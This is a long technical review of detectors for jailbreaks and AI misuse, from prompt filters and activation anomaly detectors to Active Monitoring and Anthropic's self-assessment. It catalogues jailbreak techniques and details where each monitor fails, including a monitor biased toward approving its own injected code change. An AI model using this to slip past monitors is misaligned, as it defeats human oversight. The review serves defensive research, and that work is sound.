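### What AdaptiveGuard counts as ordinary

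Yang's team tested the detector on 1,050 "out-of-distribution" prompts and 954 "in-distribution" ones. The out-of-distribution prompts were unsafe requests rewritten with ten jailbreak techniques, including ciphers, role-play, computer code and translation into Zulu. The detector caught 95.5% of these jailbreaks when the threshold was set at the 99th percentile of the training prompts' distances, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks.

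"In-distribution" here means a plainly worded prompt like those in Aegis, whether or not it is harmful. Of the 954 in-distribution prompts, 640 were unsafe and 314 were safe. The published rates imply about 33 alarms on this group, or 3.5%. The paper doesn't report how many of those alarms were for safe prompts, so 3.5% isn't a false-positive rate in the usual sense. If all 33 were for safe prompts, the detector flagged more than 10% of the safe prompts.

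The high share of correct alarms also depends on the test set, 52% of which was jailbreaks. That share would be much lower in real traffic, where attacks are rare. Some detectors are even designed around a high attack rate. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026), which describes a prompt injection detector, sets the threshold partly by aiming to flag about half of all items.

Length may also have made the test easier. AdaptiveGuard learned what is ordinary from prompts of under 100 characters, and several of the ten techniques wrap a request in a much longer text. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that text length and position in the conversation alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on a standard test of injection detectors. If a customer pasted in a long toll invoice, AdaptiveGuard might score it as just as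 unusual as an attack.

### Learning from flagged prompts

When AdaptiveGuard flags a prompt as out-of-distribution, it updates itself by adjusting a small set of added parameters, which helps preserve its earlier training. To test this, Yang's team took the jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged, held out 50 from each technique, and updated AdaptiveGuard on the rest, one at a time, as examples of unsafe prompts.

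AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard updated in the same way. Base64 and Zulu took longer. A single copy updated on all ten techniques in turn caught every held-out jailbreak. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, stayed at about 85% on the original Aegis prompts.

This is good evidence that a filter can learn a new technique from very few examples once someone has confirmed they are attacks. But the experiment left out the detector's false alarms. In a live system, harmless prompts would also trigger updates, and if the system treated them as unsafe, the filter would learn to block similar ones. Piet and colleagues saw similar damage from mistaken labels when their weaker detectors retrained themselves. The Zulu updates are a particular worry because the team never checked whether AdaptiveGuard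 would still accept a harmless question in Zulu.

### Unusual but harmless, harmful but ordinary

No study here fully reports both characteristic errors, and only one tested its detector against an attacker trying to evade it.

| Study | Unusual but harmless prompts | Harmful prompts in ordinary prose | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon and Kamfonas | Found high scores, but gave no rates by type | Tested 23 jailbreaks and missed all of them | Not tested |
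| Jain and colleagues | Gave only an overall false-positive rate | Passed plain harmful requests by design | Tested |
| Alshaalan and Rodrigues | Included several languages, but gave no separate rates | Tested only machine-made text | Not tested |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Tested harmless prompts that sound risky, after refitting | Tested | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | Not tested | Counted as ordinary | Not tested |

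Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 works across languages and specialised fields. One version had an AUROC of at least 0.976 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages, and both versions exceeded 0.99 on harmful requests about code. But they didn't score harmless prompts separately by language or field. A detector that flagged everything written in Hindi would catch all the toxic prompts in Hindi, but it would be useless to Hindi speakers because it would also flag their harmless prompts.

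They did test T3 on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, from a benchmark called OR-Bench, but only after refitting it to 3,500 of the benchmark's own harmless prompts. On the same reading of the published rates as before, T3 then missed 22% to 25% of the harmful prompts at a 5% false-positive rate, while LlamaGuard missed 15%. The version fitted to general instructions could well do worse. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) reports that an activation-based detector became less accurate when the routine harmless prompts in the test were replaced with harmless prompts on sensitive themes, such as drug use in a story.

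On the human-labelled portion of another test, WildGuardMix, T3 missed 37% to 38% of the prompts that counted as harmful. However, Ganguly's team counted every prompt marked "adversarial" as harmful, even if the request itself was innocent, so a detector could score better by wrongly flagging those innocent requests.

The second kind of error casts doubt on T3's central assumption, that harmful prompts must look atypical. Ganguly's team also tested a simple Mahalanobis detector fitted only to safe prompts. Its AUROC on AdvBench was 0.27, so it rated a plain harmful request as more typical than a safe prompt 73% of the time. T3 does far better on the same requests, so a detector's accuracy depends heavily on how it measures what is typical.

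The best evidence that T3 can catch harmful prompts in ordinary prose comes from a test on HILL, a technique that rephrases harmful requests as a student's questions. T3 caught 44 of 46 such prompts. However, the harmless prompts in that test were general questions and instructions from Dolly, so T3 may have flagged the attacks for their shared phrasing. A fairer test would include real students' chemistry questions among the harmless prompts.

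T3 failed on hh-rlhf, a dataset of paired AI answers in which human raters preferred one answer and rejected the other. Ganguly and colleagues used the preferred answers as safe examples and tested whether T3 could detect the rejected ones. Its AUROC was about 0.5, which is chance level, and no other method did much better. Ganguly and colleagues blame the data, because many of the "safe" answers contained profanity and other toxic material, and the two answers in a pair were often nearly identical. They conclude that T3 needs carefully chosen safe examples. Yet the paper's appendix lists hh-rlhf among the sources of the safe prompts used to fit T3 for its main tests.

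## Scoring how unusual the model's internal activations are

Perplexity filters and T3 use only a prompt's text, so a jailbreak written in ordinary prose can pass them. It may still produce unusual activations in the model. If a model refuses a plain harmful request but answers it inside a jailbreak, it must process the two prompts differently at some point. If it also processes the jailbreak differently from ordinary requests, a detector fitted to activations from ordinary requests could catch an attack whose wording is new.

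A language model computes its activations in a stack of layers (32 in many small open models). A jailbreak only has to prevent a refusal at the end of the stack, so traces of the harmful request may survive in earlier layers. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found such traces in models that accept images as well as text. They trained a simple classifier at each layer to estimate the probability that an input was unsafe. On average, jailbreaks scored below plain harmful requests but clearly above safe inputs.

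Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern in text models in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. In the middle layers, the activations for AutoDAN jailbreaks lay closer to those for known harmful prompts than to those for known harmless ones. In deeper layers, they moved towards the harmless ones.

But a jailbreak doesn't have to produce unusual activations. A model may process a false claim of authorisation just as it would a true one, and its activations would then be ordinary.

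### The Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance that AdaptiveGuard uses can also score the activations of the protected model. Unlike plain distance, it accounts for some activations normally varying much more than others.

For a single activation *x* with mean μ and variance σ², the correction is to divide the squared distance by the variance, giving (*x* − μ)²/σ². For several activations that vary independently, these terms add up:

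*d*²(*x*) = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − μᵢ)²/σᵢ²

Suppose a model had only two activations, with a harmless mean of (0, 0), variances of 4 and 1, and no correlation. Two new prompts would then score as follows:

- (4, 0) has a squared distance of 4²/4 + 0²/1 = 4.
- (0, 3) has a squared distance of 0²/4 + 3²/1 = 9.

The point (0, 3) is closer to the mean than (4, 0) in straight-line distance, but it is more unusual. If the harmless activations are normally distributed, about 14% of harmless prompts are at least as unusual as (4, 0), and only about 1% are at least as unusual as (0, 3). A threshold at a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9 would therefore give a false-positive rate of about 1%.

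Real activations often rise and fall together. Suppose two activations each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The point (1, 1) is then typical, while (1, −1) is very rare, even though both are the same plain distance from the mean. To allow for this, we can look for a matrix *W* that rotates and stretches the data until the new coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. If Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds each activation's variance and each pair's tendency to vary together, *W* must satisfy *W*Σ*W*ᵀ = *I*. It follows that *W*ᵀ*W* = Σ⁻¹, so the ordinary squared distance in the new coordinates is

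*d*²(*x*) = ‖*W*(*x* − μ)‖² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ *W*ᵀ*W* (*x* − μ) = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

This gives about 1 for the point (1, 1) and 20 for (1, −1).

Estimating Σ is the hard part in practice. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations for each token, so Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer example prompts than activations, the estimated Σ has no inverse, so researchers have to simplify it or reduce the number of dimensions first.

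### Mechanistic anomaly detection on "quirky" models

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for answers that a model reaches in an unusual way, without assuming what triggers them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote about the idea in 2022. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested it in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), using models they had trained to answer in two ways.

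Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, city populations, text sentiment and other subjects. In the training data, prompts with one of 16 "Alice-like" names had correct answers, while those with one of 16 "Bob-like" names had answers from a faulty rule of thumb that was sometimes right by luck.

Johnston's team fitted each detector to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The team then used hard questions and twelve new names of each type to test whether the detector scored Bob-like prompts higher than Alice-like ones. Both groups of test prompts had harder questions and different names than the fitting data, so those changes alone couldn't explain a difference in scores between the groups.

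Some detectors used the activations directly. Others used attribution, an estimate of how much each part of the model pushes the answer towards yes or no. The team scored these measurements with the Mahalanobis distance or with the local outlier factor, which compares the density of ordinary examples around a point with the density around its neighbours.

The Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC across all tasks of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The best method on each model did only slightly better, at 0.852 and 0.762. A method that rephrased each question and measured how much the answer changed scored 0.506 on Mistral, about the same as guessing.

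The averages hide a very wide spread between tasks. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors, followed by the best detector's.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
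| Natural-language inference | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The detectors scored near chance on Llama in natural-language inference, which means judging whether one statement follows from another. These results are weak evidence of how well the detectors work, because Llama hadn't learned to answer the two groups differently on the test questions, so there was no anomaly to find. Llama's results on hemispheres and science are weak evidence for the same reason.

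In Mistral's results on inference, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of only 0.513 with activations but 0.957 with attribution. The two ways of answering did differ inside the model, but the distance between activations barely reflected that difference. Someone choosing a detector for unknown attacks could not tell in advance which measurement would work.

On the city population and sentiment tasks, the detectors did no better than chance on average, even though Llama had learned the faulty rules for both. Over 99% of the easy science questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". This unintended shift may have outweighed the difference in difficulty.

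Trying more detectors didn't help much. Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor, both applied to activations, succeeded and failed on nearly the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation with an attribution detector was lower, at 0.60, but simply combining activations and attribution did not improve results.

Johnston and colleagues got better results when a detector could also learn from the unlabelled test prompts. The best such method had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. But anomalies were common in those prompts. Attacks are rare in real traffic, so a detector would learn less about them from unlabelled data.

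The high scores may reflect differences between the prompts rather than in how the model reasoned. In an earlier version of the test, every ordinary prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one the name Bob. Adding more names made detection on Mistral harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition, which suggests that the detectors had partly been recognising names. On modular addition, Mistral behaved almost the same on ordinary and anomalous prompts, yet the best detector separated them with an AUROC of 0.999. It was probably responding to something in the prompts rather than to a change in how the model answered.

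### What the jailbreak detectors learn from

Several detectors monitor activations to catch real jailbreaks, but not all are anomaly detectors. Zhou and Shi (2025), in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, describe "abnormal detection" through "hidden state forensics" and report an average accuracy of 98.54% on jailbreaks. They trained a small neural network on 400 ordinary requests and 400 attacks from four sources, then tested it on new examples from the same sources. Because it was trained on attacks, the network is a learned filter, and this accuracy does not measure how well it handles a new kind of attack.

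The same is true of a classifier in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026), which learns from labelled jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The paper's headline figures measure the effect of skipping the layers that the classifier scored as most suspicious. On a Llama model without its safety training, this blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts.

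*Alert* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the detection of novel attacks. Its detector, ALERT, was trained on harmless prompts and plain harmful requests but no jailbreaks, so every jailbreak in the test is new to it. ALERT is still a learned filter, because it detects resemblance to harmful examples.

Liang's and Zhang's detectors both end with an anomaly detection step that models only safe prompts, but they also use plain harmful requests to select what to measure.

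| Detector | Harmful examples used | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, as in Johnston and colleagues | None | Distance from ordinary activations |
| Learning to Detect, by Liang and colleagues | Plain harmful requests | A pattern across layers unlike that of safe inputs |
| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, by Zhang and colleagues | Plain harmful requests | A pattern across layers unlike that of safe prompts |
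| ALERT, by Lin and colleagues | Plain harmful requests | Resemblance to harmful requests |
| Hidden-state forensics, by Zhou and Shi | Jailbreaks | Resemblance to known jailbreaks |

### How the three detectors for unseen attacks work

**Learning to Detect** starts with the layer classifiers described above. Liang's team trained them on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs. The safe ones were questions about pictures, the unsafe ones came from AdvBench, and an image generator supplied a matching picture for each. At layer *l*, the classifier turns the activations *e*ˡ into a probability of being unsafe:

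*C*ₗ(*e*ˡ) = sigmoid( *w*ᵀ*e*ˡ + *b* )

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each layer's classifier has its own weights *w* and *b*, and the team kept only layers whose classifier was at least 90% accurate on validation data. These classifiers turn each input into a short list of probabilities, *S*.

An auto-encoder then learns the usual patterns in these lists from 320 safe inputs. This network compresses each list and tries to rebuild it. The rebuilt list, *Ŝ*, should be close to *S* for a safe input and further from it for an unfamiliar pattern, so the anomaly score is the squared error ‖*Ŝ* − *S*‖².

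The layer classifiers mattered more than the auto-encoder. Replacing the auto-encoder with simple thresholds lowered the average AUROC from 0.97–0.98 to 0.86–0.88. Running the auto-encoder on raw activations, without the classifiers, lowered it the most. Much of the detector's accuracy therefore comes from labelled harmful requests, although 320 examples may be too few to learn what raw activations normally look like.

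**Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK)** uses ranks instead of distances. Zhang's team assembled 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. In each layer, the detector compares a new prompt's last-token activations with those of all 1,600 references and sorts the references from nearest to furthest. It records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. If the ten nearest references are all harmless, the average is 5.5, the lowest possible. If 40 harmful references come first and the next ten are harmless, the average is 45.5.

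The result is a list with one rank per layer. An isolation forest, fitted only to lists from harmless inputs, then tests whether this list is unusual. It repeatedly splits the data at random points and gives a high score to any list that only a few splits separate from the rest.

**ALERT** works in a single early layer, the fourth. There the model computes two lists of numbers, *h*_c and *h*_g, and multiplies them entry by entry:

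*h* = *h*_c ⊙ *h*_g

When the two lists are multiplied entry by entry, a strong signal in one disappears if the matching entry in the other is close to zero. Lin and colleagues found that the entries most useful for spotting harmful prompts overlapped between the lists about as often as expected by chance. They therefore trained one classifier on each list before the multiplication and averaged the two results. In a test on AutoDAN jailbreaks with Llama 3, this raised accuracy from 49% to 94%.

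ALERT also measures how far each token lies from the average harmless and average harmful prompt, but it gives less weight to distant tokens, whereas an anomaly detector would treat them as the main evidence. Jailbreaks often surround a harmful request with odd text, and reducing the weight of that text makes the request easier to recognise. The reweighting raised accuracy further, to 98%.

The three designs use different layers of the model. ALERT uses the fourth layer because harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts differed most around that layer. MTK performed better with the deeper half of the layers than with the shallower half, and best with all of them. Lin's team chose its layer partly by looking at AutoDAN, one of the three attacks in the final test, so AutoDAN was not entirely new to the design even though the classifiers never trained on it.

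### Detection rates at low false-positive rates

Learning to Detect has the highest AUROC of the three. Liang and colleagues tested it on six attacks, and its average AUROC was 0.982 on the model LLaVA, 0.984 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.971 on CogVLM. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, it caught an average of only 49%, 76% and 72% of the attacks on these models, respectively. The table shows the results on LLaVA.

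| Attack | How it hides the request | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | In specially built and altered images | 0.999 | 98.0% |
| VAJM | With small computed changes to an image | 0.996 | 79.7% |
| FC-Attack | In a flowchart | 0.990 | 47.7% |
| UMK | With computed changes to image and text | 0.976 | 22.3% |
| JOOD | By transforming it into an unfamiliar form | 0.967 | 44.3% |
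| MML | By encoding it across text and image | 0.965 | 0.0% |

With the threshold at the 99th percentile of safe inputs, the detector missed every MML attack on all three models. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, its F1 score on MML was above 0.9 on each model. Nearly all the MML attacks must therefore score higher than about 90% of safe inputs but below the top 1%, as with the hypothetical detector that has an AUROC of 0.90 but catches nothing at a strict threshold.

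The exact numbers are uncertain because this test used only about 100 safe inputs. A false-positive rate of 1% then allows only one false alarm, so a couple of odd safe inputs can change the result a great deal. Still, the failure on MML was avoidable, at least on CogVLM. GradSafe, a detector that examines the model's gradients (how its output would respond to small changes in its parameters), caught all the MML attacks on that model at the same false-positive rate, but only 48% on LLaVA and 10% on Qwen. It did badly on most of the other attacks on CogVLM, so the two detectors respond to different things.

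Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on ten attacks and four text models. Its average AUROC was 0.940, ranging from 0.835 to 0.990, and it beat seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations. The attacks included machine-made text, role-play and translation into Zulu. All of this is encouraging for detection without examples of jailbreaks, but the results again depend heavily on the threshold. For GCG attacks, the detection rates were:

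| False-positive rate | GCG attacks caught by MTK |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 5% | 93% |
| 2.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 19% |

The last row is the most relevant to a large public service, since Anthropic's classifiers refuse an even smaller share of real traffic. MTK missed four in five attacks there, even though a perplexity filter easily catches GCG. A weak score might still be useful if a monitor pooled it over many prompts.

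Lin's team reports accuracy instead of AUROC. Its test sets contain about as many jailbreaks as harmless prompts. ALERT averaged 96% on Llama 3, 94% on Mistral and 90% on Vicuna across three attacks: AutoDAN, Adaptive Attack and CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as code. The team wrote a harmless prompt to match each harmful request in topic and structure, which makes the test harder than one that uses general instructions as the harmless prompts.

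ALERT raised quite a few false alarms that these averages don't show. One test set, based on the benchmark XSTest, had 40 jailbreaks of each kind and 39 harmless prompts. The published scores imply that ALERT on Llama 3 caught every jailbreak but flagged 3 of the harmless prompts (8%). It flagged 1 on Mistral and 11 (28%) on Vicuna, where it also caught only 26 of the 40 AutoDAN jailbreaks. The samples are small, but a detector with error rates close to these would be too inaccurate to block prompts on its own.

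ALERT's results show that it can catch attacks that one learned filter, the target models' own refusal training, misses. The jailbreaks in its tests got past that training more than 90% of the time on average. But those models are small and fairly old, and getting past them is much easier than getting past a current commercial model with a separate classifier.

### Harmless prompts with alarming keywords

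Zhang and colleagues tested how often detectors flag "pseudo-malicious" prompts, which are harmless but contain alarming words, such as "How to make a bomb-shaped cake?" They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary instructions, then gave it pseudo-malicious prompts from OR-Bench.

Some detectors did much worse on these prompts. SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to judge each prompt, flagged 55% of them. HSF, a classifier that reads activations from the last layer, flagged 32%. MTK flagged only 2%, though it caught 95% of GCG attacks.

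MTK had an advantage, however. A quarter of its harmless reference prompts come from OR-Bench, which may be why it flagged OR-Bench prompts less often than ordinary instructions. Zhang's team also added OR-Bench prompts to the other detectors' training data, which makes the comparison fairer. SelfDefend then flagged 26% and HSF 27%. SmoothLLM and SaP matched or beat MTK's 2%, but they caught fewer attacks, at 81% and 41% respectively.

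So MTK probably makes better use of such examples than the competing methods do. The test doesn't show how it would treat alarming but harmless prompts from an unfamiliar source, such as a nurse's questions about overdoses or a novelist's about poison. The main evaluation has the same weakness. The paper describes the reference and test prompts as coming from different datasets, but both sets include harmless prompts from OR-Bench and harmful requests from AdvBench.

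The choice of references affects detection performance. The average AUROC on Llama 2 was 0.880 when the harmless half came from one dataset and the harmful half from another, compared with about 0.94 for the usual mixture. An operator could add examples from its own traffic, but detection would then depend on whether it had anticipated the right kinds of harmless prompt.

### Separating the attack from its topic and format

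A detector that flags jailbreaks and lets general instructions through might be responding to the attack, the harmful topic or the jailbreak's odd format. Each possibility would lead to different results on other kinds of prompt.

| Test prompt | If it responds to topic | If it responds to format | If it responds to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction | Passes | Passes | Passes |
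| Harmless question on a sensitive topic | Flags | Passes | Passes |
| Harmless question in a jailbreak's format | Passes | Flags | Passes |
| Jailbreak | Flags | Flags | Flags |

A test with only general instructions and jailbreaks covers the first and last rows, where all three give the same result. Zhou and Shi, for example, found that GCG attacks activated 13.2 times as many neurons as ordinary requests in one layer of Llama 2. But each attack combined a harmful request with a string of nonsense, and the ordinary requests had neither, so the difference could come from the harmful topic, the nonsense or a change in how the model handles the request.

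Lin's matched prompts and Zhang's alarming questions cover the second row. They are good evidence that detection doesn't depend only on sensitive subjects, at least for familiar kinds of question. But Lin's harmless prompts resemble the plain harmful requests, not the jailbreaks built from them. Putting the harmless prompts into the jailbreaks' role-play or code format would show whether ALERT responds to the format.

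An even stricter comparison would keep the topic and format fixed and vary only whether the attack works. If a detector responds to the model's change from refusing to complying, it should score successful jailbreaks higher than failed ones in the same format. An operator might want to flag failed attempts too, but a detector that scores both alike is probably reacting to the text, so it could miss a new attack in an ordinary format. Most of Lin's jailbreaks succeeded, which leaves few failures to compare.

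Because the faulty rule sometimes gave the right answer, Johnston and colleagues could also test the detector on cases where the two ways of answering agreed. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 in these cases and 0.790 when the two disagreed. The detector therefore didn't depend on the answer being wrong. This is consistent with it detecting a different way of reasoning, but equally consistent with it recognising names.

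Researchers also need to check whether activations reveal anything that the text doesn't. Kale and Vishwanath found that length and position alone can nearly solve a standard test. Zhang and colleagues themselves note that the distance between text embeddings can be enough for near-perfect accuracy on simple handwritten jailbreaks. The most convincing evidence for an activation detector would be that it catches jailbreaks that text-based detectors miss at the same false-positive rate, when the harmless prompts match the attacks in topic, length and format.

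## Judging answers and effects instead of unusual inputs

A jailbreak can read like ordinary prose and produce ordinary activations, but it succeeds only if the model gives a harmful answer. A monitor can therefore check the answer for harm, however ordinary the prompt looks.

Judging answers and effects requires a definition of harm, which an anomaly detector does not need. A harmless question passes even if its topic is rare, but so does any harm that the definition omits. This approach therefore works better against new wordings and strategies than against new kinds of harm.

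The monitor also has to detect harmful content in the answer, which is hard when attackers get the model to disguise that content, as they did against Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

Anthropic runs some of its checks on Claude's responses before delivery, when they can block the answer, and others afterwards, when they can only alert the company. An alert may still be enough to start work on a better filter.

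### How Active Monitoring tests a suspected jailbreak

A harmful answer doesn't prove that someone used a jailbreak. Models sometimes answer a plainly harmful request with no trick involved, and the classifiers that judge answers make mistakes. Active Monitoring, the second method that Piet and colleagues developed, adds a three-step experiment to test whether the suspected jailbreak also gets the model to answer other harmful questions.

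1. OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text, checks the model's answer. Only prompts that drew a harmful answer go further, because the later steps cost too much to run on all traffic.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, separates the harmful question from the text around it and puts a placeholder where the question was. It does this correctly 95% of the time.
3. The system fills the placeholder with ten other harmful questions in turn and sends each version to a small model, Mistral 7B. The Moderation API then identifies the type of harm in each answer. If the answers cover at least five types, the system raises an alarm.

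Each of the ten questions asks for a different type of harm, so the system counts types of harm instead of harmful answers. If the original prompt was a long violent story, Mistral may ignore the new questions and continue the story ten times, which gives ten harmful answers but only one type of harm. If Mistral refuses every question, the count is zero. A prompt that jailbreaks the model should produce many types.

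Piet's team calls the method unsupervised because it needs no labelled jailbreaks for training. It still depends on a learned filter, the Moderation API. Known attacks also influenced the design, because the team chose questions that Mistral and another small model, Vicuna, refused when asked directly but answered under well-known jailbreaks.

### What Active Monitoring catches and misses

At a false-positive rate of 1%, Active Monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer. (The paper's introduction gives 4.1% as the detection rate, but the results tables show that this is the miss rate.) The classifier that Piet's team retrained every week missed 0.2% at the same false-positive rate, and even the version it never retrained missed 2.0%.

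The gap is wider than those figures suggest, because the classifiers' miss rates cover all jailbreak attempts, including those that failed. Active Monitoring missed 18.5% of all attempts. Many of those misses are harmless because the model refused. In others, the jailbreak could work, but the question was too mild to draw a harmful answer. Piet and colleagues expect the system to catch such a jailbreak soon afterwards, when someone uses it with a more harmful question.

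The ranking reverses for the two machine-generated attacks that were missing from the team's dataset.

| Attack | Attempts counted | Caught by the retrained classifier | Caught by Active Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | All | 12% | 59% |
| GCG | Those that drew a harmful answer | 14% | 79% |
| AutoDAN | All | 9% | 40% |
| AutoDAN | Those that drew a harmful answer | 10% | 51% |

This is good evidence that judging effects can catch attacks that a learned filter misses. Active Monitoring caught four to five times as many, and its accuracy stayed constant over the dataset's ten months. But it missed about half of the AutoDAN prompts that worked. Piet and colleagues attribute these misses to the second step, where GPT-4o-mini struggled to separate the question from partly nonsensical text. So although the method judges effects, one step still has to interpret the prompt, and an unfamiliar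 prompt can make that step fail.

Other gaps follow from the design. A jailbreak built for a single question won't work on the other ten, so the system doesn't classify it as a jailbreak. Some prompts nearly reached the limit on how much text Mistral can handle, leaving it little room to answer. A disguise that only a more capable model can decode would probably fail the test on Mistral, even if it worked on the model under attack. An operator could avoid this last gap by running the test on its own model, but that would cost more.

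The false alarms have different causes from an anomaly detector's. Some came from harmful requests that contained no jailbreak but that Mistral answered anyway, which an operator might still want to know about. Others came from harmless conversations that the Moderation API flagged because of words such as "wound" or "abuse". Detectors that examine prompts have a similar problem with alarming keywords.

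Piet's team also tested the two methods together, running Active Monitoring on every prompt that the retrained classifier had cleared. Of the jailbreaks that the classifier missed, 57% drew a harmful answer, and Active Monitoring caught three-quarters of those. The overall detection rate rose only from 99.8% to 99.9%, while the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. The combination would matter more when a new attack like GCG first appeared and the classifier had not yet been retrained on it.

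Piet and colleagues suggest using Active Monitoring to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who could add confirmed examples to a classifier's training data. They don't recommend automatically retraining the classifier on Active Monitoring's verdicts, because it raises too many false alarms.

### Anthropic's self-assessment

Active Monitoring uses several outside models to judge one answer. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a simpler method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then records five things:

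- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
- what kind of harm it involves
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence explanation

The method needs little extra computation because it reuses the model's intermediate results from reading the conversation, which are stored in the KV cache. A separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation again. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, puts the extra computation at less than 2%, compared with nearly a quarter for some earlier safeguards.

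At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those that the classifier rated high priority.

These percentages measure agreement with another AI system, not the share of real misuse caught. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 800 of 1,000 harmful conversations and no harmless ones. Self-assessment would catch 624 of the 800, but it might catch all or none of the other 200, so its detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. Any of the 200 that it caught would count as false positives. The figures also cover all kinds of misuse, including plain requests that Claude refused, so they don't measure how well the method detects jailbreaks.

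Anthropic trains Claude's self-assessment as a learned filter. According to 凤凰网, a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, used the safety rules to generate example assessments, and Anthropic trained Claude to produce similar ones. A second stage of training rewarded Claude for six things, including flagging the right conversations, naming the right kind of harm and setting a priority close to the one Mythos Preview set.

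Anthropic also tested whether Claude would flag kinds of harm left out of its assessment training. It removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and the detection rate for them hardly fell. For fraud, it stayed at 80% to 90% or more. This is encouraging because a filter with a fixed list of topics is weakest against new kinds of harm. But Claude had surely read about fraud during its general training, so a harm that nobody had yet described would be a harder test.

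The model's general knowledge seems to account for much of the method's accuracy. Among four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations at a 1% false-positive rate, and the largest caught 96%. If that pattern holds, the method will improve as Anthropic's models do, without anyone having to collect new attacks.

### The misuse that self-assessment found

Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. In one investigation, 凤凰网 reports, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer of Anthropic's API. Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to automate scams that begin by winning the victim's trust.

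In both published cases, self-assessment caught violations in real traffic that the other safeguards had missed, which is better evidence of its added value than the 78% figure. But the cases don't establish that it catches novel jailbreaks. The customers may not have used a jailbreak, in which case the earlier safeguards failed because they didn't cover the topic or didn't combine evidence across conversations. The 100,000 violations also came from one customer, so they count as one discovery, however serious.

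Self-assessment did much worse when Anthropic tested it as a way to block attacks in real time, lowering attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. A block shows attackers which message triggered it, so they can keep rephrasing until something works. To avoid giving them this feedback, Anthropic runs the assessments in the background, where users can't see them, and keeps them out of the conversation. Each night the system groups the flags by customer, and the safety team reviews accounts with several serious ones.

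The background assessment can also help with claims of authorisation, which hackers and honest security professionals make in the same words. An administrator can note in the assessment instruction that a customer has permission to study a particular system. Claude then clears work on that system and still flags attacks on others. The permission comes from the administrator, so a user can't get it just by claiming to be authorised.

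### Whether a model can judge an answer it was tricked into giving

Self-assessment relies on the same model that the jailbreak has just manipulated. A separate classifier may be less capable, but the jailbreak hasn't already worked on it. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a "circular dependency" because the review works only if asking Claude to reflect stops the attacker's framing from influencing its judgment.

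Experiments give the objection some support. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated an action as safer and more correct when they believed it was their own than when the same action had no stated author. In one setting, this made a monitor five times more likely to approve a code change that followed a prompt injection. The effect seems to depend on the model recognising its own work, so rewording the question may not remove it.

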